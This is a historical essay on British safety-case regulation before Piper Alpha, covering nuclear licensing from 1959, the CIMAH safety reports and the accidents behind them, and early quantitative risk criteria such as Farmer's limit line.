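# UK nuclear licensing and chemical-site safety reports before Piper Alpha, and how AI writing recalls them

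## Safety reports, and the accidents that led to them

The oil and gas platform Piper Alpha exploded in the North Sea on 6 July 1988, and 167 men died. Two sets of British rules already required operators of dangerous plants to explain in writing how they kept those plants safe. Nuclear operators had worked under a licensing law since 1959. Companies with the most hazardous chemical sites had to give the government a written safety report under the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984 (CIMAH). Neither set of rules applied offshore. Wilkinson (2002), in *Safety Cases*, wrote that the offshore industry "came relatively late to safety cases" and traced nuclear safety cases back furthest.

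Accidents led to both regimes: a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, an explosion at Flixborough in 1974 and a release of dioxin at Seveso, Italy, in 1976.

### The documents and the regulator's powers

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a plant or system is safe enough for a stated use. The operator writes it, because the operator knows the plant best and is responsible for running it. Wilkinson says it must identify the equipment and management arrangements on which safety depends, set performance standards for them, and show that the operator has found the relevant risks and reduced them as far as the law requires. An independent regulator reads the case and may stop the activity if it has serious gaps. Wilkinson, who worked in offshore regulation, valued the process of writing the case more than the finished document. He found that some operators had never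 systematically examined how their own installation was designed and run until they had to prepare one.

"Safety report" is a narrower term, meaning the document that CIMAH required. People at the time often called it a safety case, as did Lord Cullen, the Scottish judge who led the Piper Alpha inquiry. In *The Development of Safety Legislation* (1996), he described its purpose as demonstrating that the manufacturer had identified the major hazards and provided adequate controls. Barrell, a senior official of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general safety regulator from 1975, considered it less demanding. He wrote in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) that CIMAH reports merely had to give certain information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the arrangements were adequate. He was defending the stricter offshore scheme against industry complaints,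 which may have led him to draw the contrast more sharply.

The value of a safety report depends a good deal on what the regulator can do with it. In his lecture, Cullen discussed licensing, which makes an activity unlawful without the regulator's licence. Britain used this method sparingly, and his examples were nuclear installations and work with asbestos. He said licensing is justified when the hazard, or at least the perceived hazard, is so great that nothing else will do. He also described two drawbacks: the licensing body has to invest heavily in expertise, and the threat to withdraw a licence is a crude sanction. The inquiry into the sinking of the drilling rig Sea Gem pointed out in 1967 that revoking the licence had been the only sanction available for enforcing safety procedures.

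A submission requirement gives the regulator less to do than an approval requirement, because the operator must send in a report but does not need it approved to operate. Under CIMAH, HSE did not formally approve or accept the report, though it could keep demanding improvements until it was satisfied with the information.

Under an acceptance regime, the regulator must formally accept the operator's safety case before the activity may lawfully go on. Britain applied this requirement offshore in 1992, on Cullen's recommendation. Under the offshore regulations, operators could also be prosecuted for departing from the procedures in their own safety cases.

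Safety rules also differ in how much they spell out, and a prescriptive rule specifies the precaution to take. For example, in 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in Northumberland and blocked the mine's only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Two years later Parliament required every seam to have at least two shafts or outlets. A goal-setting rule specifies the result and leaves the means to the person in charge. Wilkinson's example is the Factories Act 1961, which required employers to fence every dangerous part of machinery securely but did not specify which parts were dangerous or what kind of fence would do. The courts had to settle that, and Cullen recounts how they narrowed "dangerous" to what one could reasonably have foreseen.

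Cullen compared the Hartley rule with CIMAH to show why a different kind of law had become necessary. The obvious remedy for a mine with one exit is to add a second. Major accidents at chemical plants often result from several faults coinciding, and the same combination is unlikely to recur, so a rule based on one accident will probably not prevent the next. CIMAH specifically required manufacturers to produce a safety report but left the choice of precautions largely to them.

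### Windscale, 1957

The Windscale works, on the coast of north-west England, made plutonium for military use in graphite reactors called piles. Radiation causes graphite to store energy, so the operators heated the core at intervals to release that energy, a procedure known as a Wigner release. During one of these in October 1957, the core of Pile No. 1 caught fire, and significant quantities of radioactive material escaped on the 10th and 11th.

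A committee under Sir William Penney met at the Windscale works from 17 to 25 October. It interviewed 37 people and examined 73 technical exhibits, according to the abstract of its *Report on the accident at Windscale No. 1 Pile*. The report went to the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, the public body that ran Windscale. The Prime Minister, Harold Macmillan, told the Commons on 8 November that there was no evidence of significant harm to any person, animal or property, and that the accident had no bearing on the civil nuclear power stations then under construction. He spoke within a month of the fire, so his assurance about harm could cover only harm that had appeared by then.

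An MP then asked for an independent committee to investigate any future accident (Hansard, 1957). Macmillan replied that one difficulty was that all the real experts were, in one way or another, employees of the Atomic Energy Authority. The Authority also ran the piles and received the report on what had gone wrong. No licensing law required it to show an outside examiner, before a Wigner release, how the heating might get out of control and what would happen if it did.

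The government responded fairly quickly, and by July 1958 it was preparing a law on licensing and inspection (Hansard, 1958). Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act the next year. A new body, the Nuclear Installations Inspectorate (NII), would assess and inspect the licensed sites. The Act did not apply to Windscale, although the accident there had prompted it. The original scheme covered civil power production and excluded the Authority's own sites, according to a Nuclear Engineering International article on the inspectorate's fortieth anniversary. The Authority kept its exemption until the 1990s.

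### Flixborough, 1974

Flixborough is the better documented of the two British accidents, because a court of inquiry sat for 70 days and heard 173 witnesses. The Department of Employment published the court's findings as *The Flixborough disaster* (1975).

The works, in Lincolnshire, belonged to Nypro and made a raw material for nylon. One section pumped cyclohexane, a liquid much like petrol, through a chain of six reactors at 155°C and nearly nine times atmospheric pressure. On 27 March 1974 the staff found Reactor No. 5 leaking from a crack about six feet long. They met and decided to remove it, connect Reactor No. 4 directly to No. 6 and restart. Everyone at the meeting appears to have considered the connection a routine plumbing job.

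The openings on the two reactors were 28 inches across, but the largest suitable pipe on the site was 20. The reactors stood at different heights, so the pipe needed a double bend. At each end it met a bellows, a flexible steel joint that can take up movement along its length but not a sideways force. Staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that it would withstand the pressure if it were straight. Because it was bent, the pressure produced a twisting force on the bellows and a thrust of some 38 tonnes that tended to buckle the pipe. No one calculated whether the assembly could bear this, or consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The post of works engineer was vacant, and the court found that the site had no mechanical engineer with the qualifications and standing to insist on better work.

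The assembly gave way on the afternoon of Saturday 1 June 1974. The escaping cyclohexane formed a vast vapour cloud, which ignited. The explosion killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and injured 36 others on site. It damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. The toll would have been far higher on a working weekday. Some experts argued that a smaller pipe had burst first, but the court firmly concluded that the 20-inch assembly had failed first, as the minister's summary in Hansard (1975) confirms.

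Britain's regulations on modifying steam boilers did not extend to pressure systems full of hazardous chemicals, so they did not require Nypro to have a competent person examine the altered plant before restarting it. Local authorities were supposed to license the storage of dangerous liquids. Nypro held 330,000 gallons of cyclohexane, along with large stocks of other fuels and solvents, but its licences covered only 7,000 gallons of naphtha and 1,500 of gasoline. The court found that the unlicensed storage had no effect on the disaster, but called a licensing system that could produce such results useless.

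No one involved in designing or building the Flixborough plant had imagined a major disaster that happened in an instant. Nypro was preparing an emergency plan for an accident that would develop in stages. The court nonetheless described the company as very safety conscious and found no evidence that it had put production before safety. If that is right, the managers meant well but made a dangerous change without seeing that it needed analysis, and no regulation prompted them to reconsider.

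Within four weeks of the explosion, the Employment Secretary, Michael Foot, announced an expert committee on the hazards of large non-nuclear plants. It became the Advisory Committee on Major Hazards (ACMH), whose ideas shaped the later chemical rules.

### Seveso, 1976

On 10 July 1976 a reactor overheated at a chemical works near Seveso, north of Milan, after the staff had halted a batch for the weekend. The rising pressure burst a safety disc, and a cloud containing dioxin drifted over the neighbouring land. The works made an ingredient for pesticides and disinfectants, and dioxin was a highly toxic by-product.

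At Flixborough, anyone could have listed cyclohexane among the dangers, but a list of the products at Seveso would have missed the substance that did the harm. Finding it meant asking what the reaction could produce and release if it ran too hot, and no European law then required manufacturers to ask this or to send the answer to the authorities. The 1982 European directive on major industrial accidents, known as the Seveso Directive, introduced such a duty. Wilkinson thought that ideas already emerging from the British committee had influenced it significantly. CIMAH put the Directive into British law in 1984.

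### The Robens report and the 1974 Act

A government committee had partly anticipated this before Flixborough. Barbara Castle, the Employment Secretary, appointed it in May 1970 to review all of workplace safety, and chose Lord Robens, the chairman of the National Coal Board, to lead it. As an MP, Robens had questioned Macmillan about Windscale. His appointment was controversial because a tribunal had strongly criticised him and the Board over the 1966 Aberfan disaster, in which a coal tip collapsed onto a Welsh village.

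The Robens committee (1972), in *Safety and Health at Work*, warned that industry was storing and using explosive and flammable materials on a scale "undreamed of even a decade ago". It noted that much preventive law had followed disasters nobody had foreseen, and said that a safety system also had to consider future possibilities. But its main complaint was that there was too much law. There were nearly 500 sets of detailed rules under nine groups of statutes. Regulations from 1903 on cutting files by hand were still in force, and those for chemical works dated from 1922. The committee argued that all this detail led people to see safety as something inspectors imposed from outside. It placed primary responsibility on "those who create the risks and those who work with them".

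The Robens committee proposed a single Act of broad duties, with fewer detailed regulations beneath it, more voluntary codes and one national authority in charge. Robens called the aim self-regulation, a term that proved controversial. The Labour MP Neil Kinnock scoffed that the philosophy amounted to having less law in order to have more safety. The Trades Union Congress had told the committee that standards would suffer if inspectors could prosecute only for breaches of general duties. But as Ashton (2022) points out in *Why Robens?*, the committee also proposed a special inspection unit for major hazards and licences for some premises that handled particularly dangerous materials.

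Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. Section 2 requires employers to ensure the health and safety of their employees, and section 3 protects other people the business may put at risk, including the public. Breaching either duty is a crime. History of OSH's *Reflections on Robens* dates the creation of the Health and Safety Commission to 1974 and of HSE to 1975.

Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable", a qualification that Ashton describes as the concession needed to secure them. The phrase goes back at least to the mining laws of the 1870s, but its accepted meaning comes from Edwards v National Coal Board in 1949. Lord Justice Asquith said that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave the precaution out only if that sacrifice is grossly out of proportion to the risk.

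The test therefore favours safety. Suppose a second shut-off valve costs somewhat more than the harm it can be expected to prevent. An employer would not fit it on ordinary commercial grounds, but the law would require it because the cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm prevented. Asquith gave no figure for how large the excess must be. The employer has to prove that everything reasonably practicable was done.

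Asquith added that the owner must do this weighing before the accident. Cullen drew attention to those words because they turn a defence in court into a duty to think ahead. The 1974 Act required employers to write down a general safety policy, but not to write down the weighing for each plant and send it to the regulator. For chemical sites, safety reports later filled roughly that gap.

### Timeline, 1957 to 1992

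| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1957 | Pile No. 1 at Windscale catches fire. |
| 1959 | Parliament passes the first nuclear licensing Act. |
| 1965 | A new Nuclear Installations Act carries licensing forward. |
| 1971 | Parliament passes the first offshore safety Act, after the loss of the Sea Gem. |
| July 1972 | The Robens report reaches Parliament. |
| 1 June 1974 | The Flixborough works explodes. |
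| 1974 | Parliament passes the Health and Safety at Work Act. |
| 1975 | HSE begins work; the Flixborough court reports. |
| 1976 | Dioxin escapes at Seveso; the ACMH publishes its first report. |
| 1979 | The ACMH publishes its second report. |
| 1982 | The European Community adopts the Seveso Directive. |
| 1984 | Britain makes the CIMAH Regulations. |
| 6 July 1988 | Piper Alpha explodes. |
| 12 November 1990 | Cullen's inquiry report appears, and the government accepts all 106 recommendations. |
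| April 1991 | HSE sets up its Offshore Safety Division. |
| 1992 | Britain makes the Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations. |

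## How nuclear licensing made safety documents a condition of operating

From 1960 an electricity board needed a licence to run a nuclear power station in Britain, and to get one it had to satisfy government inspectors that the station would be safe. In practice it had to do this in writing, although the licensing sections of the *Nuclear Installations Act 1965*, which consolidated the original law of 1959, do not mention a safety report or a safety case. The inspectors asked for documents because they could not judge a reactor without them, and licence conditions later required them.

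### From the Windscale inquiries to the 1959 Act

Penney led an inquiry into the Windscale fire, and Sir Alexander Fleck examined the Atomic Energy Authority's organisation and its health and safety arrangements. In January 1958 the MP Arthur Palmer asked in Parliament whether the government was considering an independent inspectorate for all nuclear establishments. Reginald Maudling, answering for the government, thought the Authority should study Fleck's report first (Hansard, 1958).

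Two weeks later, on 10 February, the government announced that it would license and inspect reactors on land, but only those owned by bodies other than the Authority. According to Hansard (1958), these owners would also have to compensate anyone their reactors harmed, even if the accident was unavoidable, and insure against the cost. Separately, Hansard records a minister telling the Commons in July that the Authority was strengthening its own safety branch in response to Fleck's recommendations.

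The proposed law was mainly for commercial nuclear power. The electricity boards were building several stations, and a private company, Associated Electrical Industries, had just started up a research reactor at Aldermaston. Until then the government had relied on the Authority's advice. In April 1958 a minister said he had given the Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB) no general directions on limiting the danger from a breakdown. He explained that the Board's designers had worked closely with the Authority's safety branch and that a formal code of practice was on its way (Hansard, 1958).

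Lord Mills, the Minister of Power, introduced the Bill in the Lords on 13 November. In his speech (Hansard, 1958), he named Windscale only once, saying that claims from the accident had come to less than £100,000. He was defending the £5 million of insurance cover that each licensee would have to hold.

Insurance took up a large part of the Bill. Maudling told the Commons in February 1959 that the legal liability of private reactor owners was in some doubt (Hansard, 1959). The Bill settled this by making licensees liable for any injury or damage caused by radioactivity from their sites, even if they had not been negligent. Parliament would decide what to do about claims above £5 million.

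Some members suspected that this limit was the Bill's real purpose. Lord Wilmot, speaking for the opposition, pointed out that nearly all the expected licensees were public bodies. He believed they already had unlimited liability, so the Bill would reduce the public's protection. In December another peer asked whether ministers simply wanted to spare private users the cost of accidents, as Hansard (1958) records. Sir Frank Soskice added in the Commons that a 1946 Act already let ministers license nuclear plants. Maudling argued that the older powers could not give "regular and definite assurance" that operators were meeting the highest safety standards.

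Insurance had shaped the Bill, as its critics said, but capping liability alone would not have required an inspectorate or licence conditions covering everything from design to maintenance. The MP David Price compared the scheme with the early law on motor cars, which required drivers to hold both a licence and third-party insurance. The criticism may also have improved the Bill. In November it allowed ten years for claims. Wilmot objected that radiation injuries might take twenty years to appear, and by February the period was thirty years.

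The Bill received Royal Assent on 9 July 1959, according to the index in Hansard. The Act came into force on 1 April 1960, the date the government had announced in Hansard (1959). The legislation was first announced only four months after the Windscale fire, which supports the view that the fire prompted it, but the growth of commercial nuclear power better explains its contents.

### The Atomic Energy Authority's exemption

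The 1965 Act kept the Authority's exemption by banning any person "other than the Authority" from using a site for a reactor without a licence. Calder Hall, which opened in 1956 as the country's first nuclear power station, belonged to the Authority and so did not need a licence.

Lord Mills defended the exemption by saying that the Authority's work was mostly experimental, so inspectors would have to follow it from day to day and know as much about advanced research as its own scientists. That would require a much larger inspectorate or cause delays. He also said that the Authority already had an absolute legal duty to prevent radioactive injury and damage, and was carrying out Fleck's recommendations. Maudling asked who would guard the guards, and concluded that it was "rather pointless" to license the people who knew most about the subject.

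The Authority would have been difficult to inspect for these reasons, but they are less convincing as grounds for not inspecting it, since the Authority had been just as expert in October 1957. Instead of requiring a licence, the government proposed that the Prime Minister direct the Authority to follow the licensing department's codes of practice as far as practicable and keep the department informed. Government departments were also exempt, on the ground that one department did not license another.

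The new inspectors also depended on the Authority for knowledge. Mills expected that some safety work could be done only by the Authority as long as it led British nuclear research, and he called close contact with it imperative. He also promised an advisory committee of nuclear safety experts. Ministers told the Commons that they had chosen Fleck to chair it (Hansard, 1960).

The exemption ended in stages. At the start of the 1970s the Authority's production and reprocessing work, including Windscale, passed to a new company, British Nuclear Fuels Limited (BNFL), which needed licences. By October 1976 the NII was inspecting BNFL's operating establishments as licensed sites, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1976). In 1987 the NII began regulating the refuelling of nuclear submarines at the naval dockyards, after the government brought in contractors to run the dockyards. The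 Authority lost its own exemption earlier in the 1990s than the atomic weapons plants at Aldermaston and Burghfield, which lost theirs in 1997.

### What the Acts said

The 1965 Act contains few technical safety rules. Section 1 makes it an offence to install or operate a reactor without a site licence, with a maximum penalty of five years in prison and a £500 fine. Only a corporate body may hold a licence, and it may not transfer the licence.

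Section 4 gave the Minister most of the practical power. The Minister had to attach to each new licence whatever conditions seemed "necessary or desirable in the interests of safety", and could add, change or cancel conditions later. The section lists subjects the conditions might cover, including the design, siting, construction, operation, modification and maintenance of the plant, and preparations for emergencies, but it does not list a safety report. Breaking a condition was a crime for the licensee and for anyone with duties on the site who committed the breach. The licensee had to post copies of the conditions where people with duties on the site could read them.

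Very little of this was new in 1965. Mills had described the same arrangement in 1958, with licences, inspectors to advise the Minister, and safety conditions on design, operation and maintenance. The changes of the mid-1960s came mainly from international agreements on nuclear liability. Ministers introduced an amending Bill in November 1964, and the minister in charge began by discussing liability and compensation (Hansard, 1964). Parliament combined the amended law into a single Act in August 1965.

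Ministers could already attach conditions to licences under the 1959 Act, and the 1965 Act kept that power with them, with the NII as their adviser. Regulations made in 1974 transferred the power to HSE, which delegated the day-to-day work to the NII. Later writers sometimes credit the 1965 Act with more than it did. McFadden (2020), for example, wrote in *Regulation of UK Nuclear Legacy Facilities* that it enabled the NII to attach conditions to licences.

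### Licensing a power station, stage by stage

The Health and Safety Executive's *United Kingdom's National Report on Compliance with the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1998) describes the licensing process fairly fully. It was published ten years after Piper Alpha, so some details may be later additions, but documents from the 1970s confirm the main steps. HSE stressed that the steps leading to a licence followed no formal rules, only a typical sequence.

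Applicants for a nuclear licence had to show that the plant would be safe and that they could manage the site. Under the 1965 Act, the Minister could tell them to notify local councils, river authorities and similar bodies, which then had three months to comment. This provision did not apply to the electricity boards' power stations. Permission to build on the land was separate and did not entitle an applicant to a nuclear licence.

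The applicant first wrote safety guidelines for the station's design. Once the regulator accepted these, the applicant submitted its safety arguments for each part of the design when that part was firm enough to assess. The inspectors could ask for further analysis or design changes.

The NII assessed the proposals against its own principles. Its 1979 principles, which are on the website of today's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), state that a review of the licensee's proposals must come before any advice on a licence. The licensee was to present the proposals in "a safety report and other supporting information". The abstract of *The application of safety criteria in the assessment of nuclear power plants* (1978) describes assessments that covered normal operation, accidents, and the plant's protection against faults.

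Inspectors kept examining a reactor's design after the licence was granted. In the early 1970s the NII stopped construction of a new reactor at Hartlepool because an inspector was unhappy with the design of its boilers. The redesign and modifications took nearly 18 months and cost the CEGB a lot of money. In his account in Nuclear Engineering International, Laurence Williams, the NII's chief inspector in 1999, says the CEGB worried that inspectors would again demand changes late in construction. This led to the pre-construction safety report, which let the NII and the CEGB deal with the main objections before the concrete was poured. The CEGB had a commercial reason to want the report, because it reduced the risk of another expensive halt.

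Before the station ran, the operator produced a pre-operational safety report. The 1965 Act has no separate stages for loading fuel and starting the reactor, because one licence covered both installing and operating it. The stages came from licence conditions, which could forbid the operator to take a particular step without the regulator's formal consent. This let inspectors compare the plant as built with the design they had assessed.

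A station safety report covered the working plant. HSE described a condition that required each station to shut down every two or three years for inspection and maintenance. The operator then needed the inspectors' consent to restart, which they gave after reviewing the maintenance work, the station's recent performance and the safety case.

Regular reviews of this kind had begun well before 1988. In the late 1960s, engineers found that some steel bolts and other fixings inside the Magnox reactors, Britain's first generation of nuclear power stations, were rusting quickly in the hot carbon dioxide that cooled the core. The rust took up more room than the steel and strained the bolts until they broke. The operators lowered the gas temperature to below 370°C, and every station began an annual inspection and assessment. No one had expected the rusting when the stations opened, so the original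 safety documents could not have shown that the stations would stay safe.

The Act listed modification of the plant among the subjects that licence conditions could cover, so the regulator could require an operator to justify a change before making it. A nuclear operator that breached its licence by making a change like the one at Flixborough would have committed a crime.

The first stations were expected to work safely for 20 to 25 years, but by 1980 their operators clearly meant to run them for much longer. The NII wanted to review each station afresh and as a whole, because years of small checks could miss the overall effects of ageing. These long-term safety reviews began in 1987 with Bradwell in Essex, and the last finished in 1995. The operator sent HSE more than 40 detailed reports for each station.

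The reviews had to confirm that the plant was still safe enough, identify anything that might limit its remaining life, and compare it with modern standards. HSE expected the operator to make all reasonably practicable improvements, but did not expect a station from the early 1960s to meet every modern standard. These reviews were the newest part of the system when Piper Alpha exploded, and most stations had not yet been through one.

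### What the inspectors could stop

A paper from the early 1970s, *Licensing and regulatory control of thermal power reactors in the United Kingdom*, describes the inspectorate as responsible for assessing proposed plants and inspecting them during construction, commissioning and operation, while the Minister held the licensing powers. By 1998 the chief inspector could grant licences and attach conditions on HSE's behalf.

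The regulator could refuse a licence, add conditions to an existing one, or revoke it. By 1998, nearly forty years after the first Act, it had never revoked one. Revocation would have been an awkward response to an ordinary safety problem, partly because a former licensee remained responsible for the radioactive material on the site. HSE's inspectors could also prosecute or issue formal notices under the Health and Safety at Work Act, and had done both.

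Most of the regulator's practical power lay in withholding consent. HSE would not let a reactor start or restart until the operator had finished the necessary safety work, and it called this its main enforcement activity. A delayed restart costs the operator money every day, but the delay ends as soon as the operator satisfies the inspectors. Lord Cullen's complaint that withdrawing a licence is a crude sanction therefore applies less to nuclear sites than to the Sea Gem.

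Nuclear Electric later submitted a safety case for the steel pressure vessels at Trawsfynydd in Wales, where radiation had affected the metal more than at any other station of the type. The inspectors rejected it because they thought the company was drawing conclusions from too few test results. They did not have to prove that the vessels would fail, since the company was responsible for showing that they were safe. Nuclear Electric decided that getting enough data would cost too much, and in July 1993 it announced that the station would close.

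Jim Furness of the NII pointed out a limit to this power at the inspectorate's fortieth anniversary conference. Withholding consent to start up has little effect on an operator that has permanently shut its reactor, even though the site may remain dangerous for decades.

### The 36 standard conditions

Every nuclear site licence now carries the same 36 conditions, which ONR describes as a standard set. Condition 14 requires the licensee to have arrangements for producing and assessing safety cases. Brookes-Mann (2017), in *UK Nuclear Safety Cases*, assumes that it has been there since the beginning, writing that the 1965 Act "stipulates a number of Licence Conditions", including condition 14.

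The Act required the Minister to choose conditions but left their wording open, so it did not itself make safety documents a condition of operating. In 1959 Maudling expected the conditions to vary with the circumstances, and Soskice thought they would become comprehensive "in due course". A standard set came later. HSE printed one in its 1998 report and said that it had "evolved", but gave no date.

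The full set of 36 conditions appears to be more recent still, probably dating from the late 1990s, although many of the individual conditions must be older. Condition 36 deals with changes to a licensee's organisation. The NII introduced it in response to staff cuts and the growing use of contractors, which had become a serious concern after the government privatised the newer nuclear stations in 1996. When HSE discussed staff cuts in 1998, it said its existing powers under the licence were sufficient, but the new condition was in place by the anniversary conference in November 1999.

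The main requirements had these sources:

| Requirement | Source |
|---|---|
| Hold a licence before building or operating | The 1959 Act, continued in 1965 |
| Obey the conditions of the licence | The 1959 Act, continued in 1965 |
| Submit a safety report before licensing | The NII's practice, stated in its principles by 1979 |
| Submit a safety report before construction | An arrangement that followed the Hartlepool dispute in the early 1970s |
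| Get consent before restarting a reactor | A licence condition |
| Have arrangements for producing safety cases | Standard condition 14, of uncertain date |

### The phrase "safety case"

When Mills and Maudling introduced the 1959 Act, they talked about conditions, inspectors and codes of practice. Neither spoke of a safety case or a safety report. By the 1970s, "safety report" was the usual name for the operator's document, and it was the NII's term in 1979.

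The undated appendix *Licensing of PWR's in the United Kingdom* does use the newer phrase. It makes the electricity company responsible for preparing "the safety case" for building and operating a station, and the NII responsible for reviewing it. PWRs are pressurised water reactors, a type Britain was considering for Sizewell in the 1980s. The appendix dates from 1979 or later, because it mentions that the NII had published its general principles. This is not necessarily the first use of the phrase, and engineers may well have been saying it before it appeared in print.

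In 1998 HSE still used the older name, "safety report", for the document produced at each stage, and used "safety case" for the whole argument that a plant was safe. A station could have many reports over its life, while its operator had to keep one case up to date. Because of the older name, a search for "safety case" will miss much of the early history.

### Choosing a starting date

The best single date for the start of the British nuclear regime is 1959, when Parliament made it unlawful to build or operate a commercial reactor without a licence and created the power to attach safety conditions. The regime could also be dated to 1 April 1960, when operators first had to comply.

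The licensing system was already five years old when the 1965 Act consolidated it, so 1965 is a weaker choice of starting date. Some papers on AI safety give that year, probably because lawyers still cite the Act.

Under a stricter definition, a safety case regime begins only when a written rule expressly requires the operator to produce a safety case. Neither Act contains such a rule, so the regime began later. The NII's 1979 principles come closer because they made a safety report the basis for deciding on a licence, but they were guidance for inspectors and did not legally bind operators. The binding rule is condition 14, which was in force by 1998, though its starting date is not firmly established.

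## How nuclear safety documents argued that a plant was safe enough

No one can build a perfectly safe reactor, so an operator had to show in its safety report which accidents the plant would withstand and why the others were unlikely enough to accept. British engineers at first designed reactors to withstand the worst accident they thought could happen. From the late 1960s they moved towards estimating how often each kind of accident would occur, so someone had to decide how rare a serious accident needed to be.

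### The maximum credible accident

The engineers who designed Britain's first nuclear stations had no method for calculating the chance that the plant would fail. They made every part very robust and added several layers of safety where they thought something might go wrong, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992).

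Engineers commonly tested a reactor design against the maximum credible accident, meaning the worst one they believed could really happen. They might suppose, for example, that a main cooling pipe broke, then calculate how much fuel would overheat, how much radioactive material would escape and what dose a person living nearby would receive. If the dose was low enough, the plant passed, on the reasoning that it could also cope with anything milder.

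The test needs only a few thorough calculations, but someone has to decide what is credible. Critchley (1984), in *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events*, recorded that nuclear engineers called a sequence of events credible if it could run to completion and incredible if it needed mechanisms "beyond reasonable belief". He added that the definition had many variants. This definition contains no number, so two competent engineers could disagree about whether a pressure vessel might split and have no agreed way to settle it.

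That judgement mattered a great deal, because engineers excluded any accident they considered incredible from the analysis, however much harm it would do. The managers at Flixborough, for instance, would presumably have left a sudden explosion off any list of credible accidents. The test also left out frequency, so a plant could pass it and still have a moderately harmful accident every few years.

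The idea survived in a modified form. Engineers still distinguish "design basis" accidents, which the plant's safety systems must be able to control, from "beyond design basis" accidents, which would happen only if several of those systems failed or something very unlikely occurred. They now also estimate how likely the worse accidents are.

### Farmer's limit line

At a 1967 international symposium on reactor siting and containment, F. R. Farmer, a safety specialist at the Atomic Energy Authority, proposed that engineers stop sorting accidents into credible and incredible ones. Instead, they would estimate the frequency of each accident and judge whether it was acceptable given the size of the radioactive release.

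*On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, by Griesmeyer and Okrent, reproduces Farmer's graph. The vertical axis gives the frequency of an accident, and the horizontal axis gives the amount of iodine-131 released, in curies, a unit of radioactivity. Farmer chose iodine-131 because it escapes easily from damaged fuel and was among the most important sources of harm in accidents at reactors of this kind. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the quantity by ten. Each fault is a point on the graph, and a limit line slopes down from left to right. A fault below the line is acceptable. If a fault lies above it, the designer has to make the accident rarer or the release smaller.

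The line has a slope of −1.5. If *R* is the size of the release and *f* the highest acceptable frequency, then

*f* = *k* / *R*^1.5

where the constant *k* sets the height of the line. A release ten times larger must therefore be about 32 times rarer. If Farmer had simply wanted every accident to contribute equally to the average yearly release, a slope of −1 would have been enough, with a tenfold larger release being ten times rarer. His steeper line was deliberately harder on large accidents.

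Farmer also suggested an overall target of fewer than 0.01 premature deaths per reactor-year, which means fewer than one death per century from a single reactor, or fewer than one a year from a hundred reactors. He thought that only a few faults at any reactor would lie close to the line, and that these would account for most of the expected deaths.

The proposed line limits the release of iodine but does not account for how many people live nearby, so engineers still had to work out the harm for each site. It also applies to one fault at a time, and many faults just below the line could together make a plant more dangerous than any one of them would alone. Beninson and Lindell, in *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities*, warned that people sometimes mistook such lines for a description of how likely accidents were, when the lines only mark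 what someone has decided to accept.

Farmer's idea was one of several. At the same symposium, Adams and Stone of the CEGB proposed limiting the risk to an individual. They suggested that people could accept an added yearly chance of death if it was smaller than the existing differences in that chance between the countries of the British Isles. Griesmeyer and Okrent noted that Adams and Stone did not discuss how an operator would show that it had met this limit. Farmer's method was more practical in this respect, because an engineer could compare each fault with the line.

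### A worked example

Suppose that a reactor's main pumps fail on average once in a hundred years, or 0.01 times a year. The failure would overheat the fuel, but a protection system should shut the reactor down first. If that system fails once in every 10,000 demands, the expected frequency of a release is

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 per year

or one release per million reactor-years. This fixes the height of the point on Farmer's graph, and the amount of iodine that would escape fixes its position from left to right.

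As an illustration, using a limit that is not Farmer's own figure, the line might allow a release of 1,000 curies once in 100,000 reactor-years. If the pump fault would release 1,000 curies, it meets the limit, because it is ten times rarer than the line requires. If it would release 10,000 curies, the limit tightens to about once in 3.2 million reactor-years, and the same fault exceeds it. The designer could then improve the protection so that it failed no more than about once in 32,000 demands, or find pumps that broke down less often.

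Griesmeyer and Okrent recorded that later British papers changed the slope to −1. On that version of the illustrative line, the limit for 10,000 curies is once in a million reactor-years, so the fault would lie exactly on it. A fairly small change in the slope can decide whether a design needs more work. Engineering alone cannot determine the right slope, because it depends on how much worse people think one large accident is than several small ones.

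### Failures with a shared cause

The multiplication is correct only if the protection is no more likely to fail when the pumps have failed than at any other time. In a similar example in the 1992 revision of its paper, HSE multiplied the frequency of pump failure, once in 100 years, by the probability that the shutdown system would fail, one in 100,000 demands. It considered the result, one in 10 million a year, remote enough to need no further precautions, provided that nothing that affected the pumps could also affect the shutdown system.

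Suppose that in the worked example the pumps and the protection share an electrical supply, and that one pump failure in a hundred happens because the supply has failed. On those occasions the protection fails too, so the fuel overheats and releases radioactive material. This would happen about once in 10,000 reactor-years (0.01 × 0.01), a hundred times more often than originally calculated. Making the protection ten times more reliable would barely reduce this frequency, because almost all the releases would result from failures of the shared supply.

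Two identical protection systems can fail together if they depend on the same supply or contain the same design fault. Engineers call this a common mode failure. HSE's remedy was diversity, which means doing the same job in different ways. For example, an assessor worried about the electrical supply might ask for one emergency pump with an electric motor and another with a steam turbine.

Diversity helps less with complicated equipment. In its 1992 revision, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) cited experiments in which programmers working separately on the same problem sometimes made similar mistakes. For safety software, it would accept a claim no better than about one failure in 10,000 demands. HSE noted in 1998 that Sizewell B, a station in Suffolk that the CEGB was designing in the early 1980s, therefore has a second protection system that does not use computers.

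### The 1979 Safety Assessment Principles

By the late 1970s the NII wanted its assessors to judge different reactors consistently. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear power reactors* (1979) gave them a common set of tests. Several used Farmer's basic idea, though with the dose to the public in place of curies of iodine and a series of steps in place of a sloping line:

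| Expected frequency of the accident | Highest dose to the public |
|---|---|
| More than once in a reactor's life of about 30 years | One-thirtieth of the annual limit |
| Less than once in a reactor's life, but more than once in a programme of about 100 reactors | The annual limit |
| Less than once in the whole programme | The Emergency Reference Level, at which the authorities would start to consider evacuation |

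Operators had to make accidents that exceeded the Emergency Reference Level as remote as was reasonably practicable. The 1979 text set no frequency for them.

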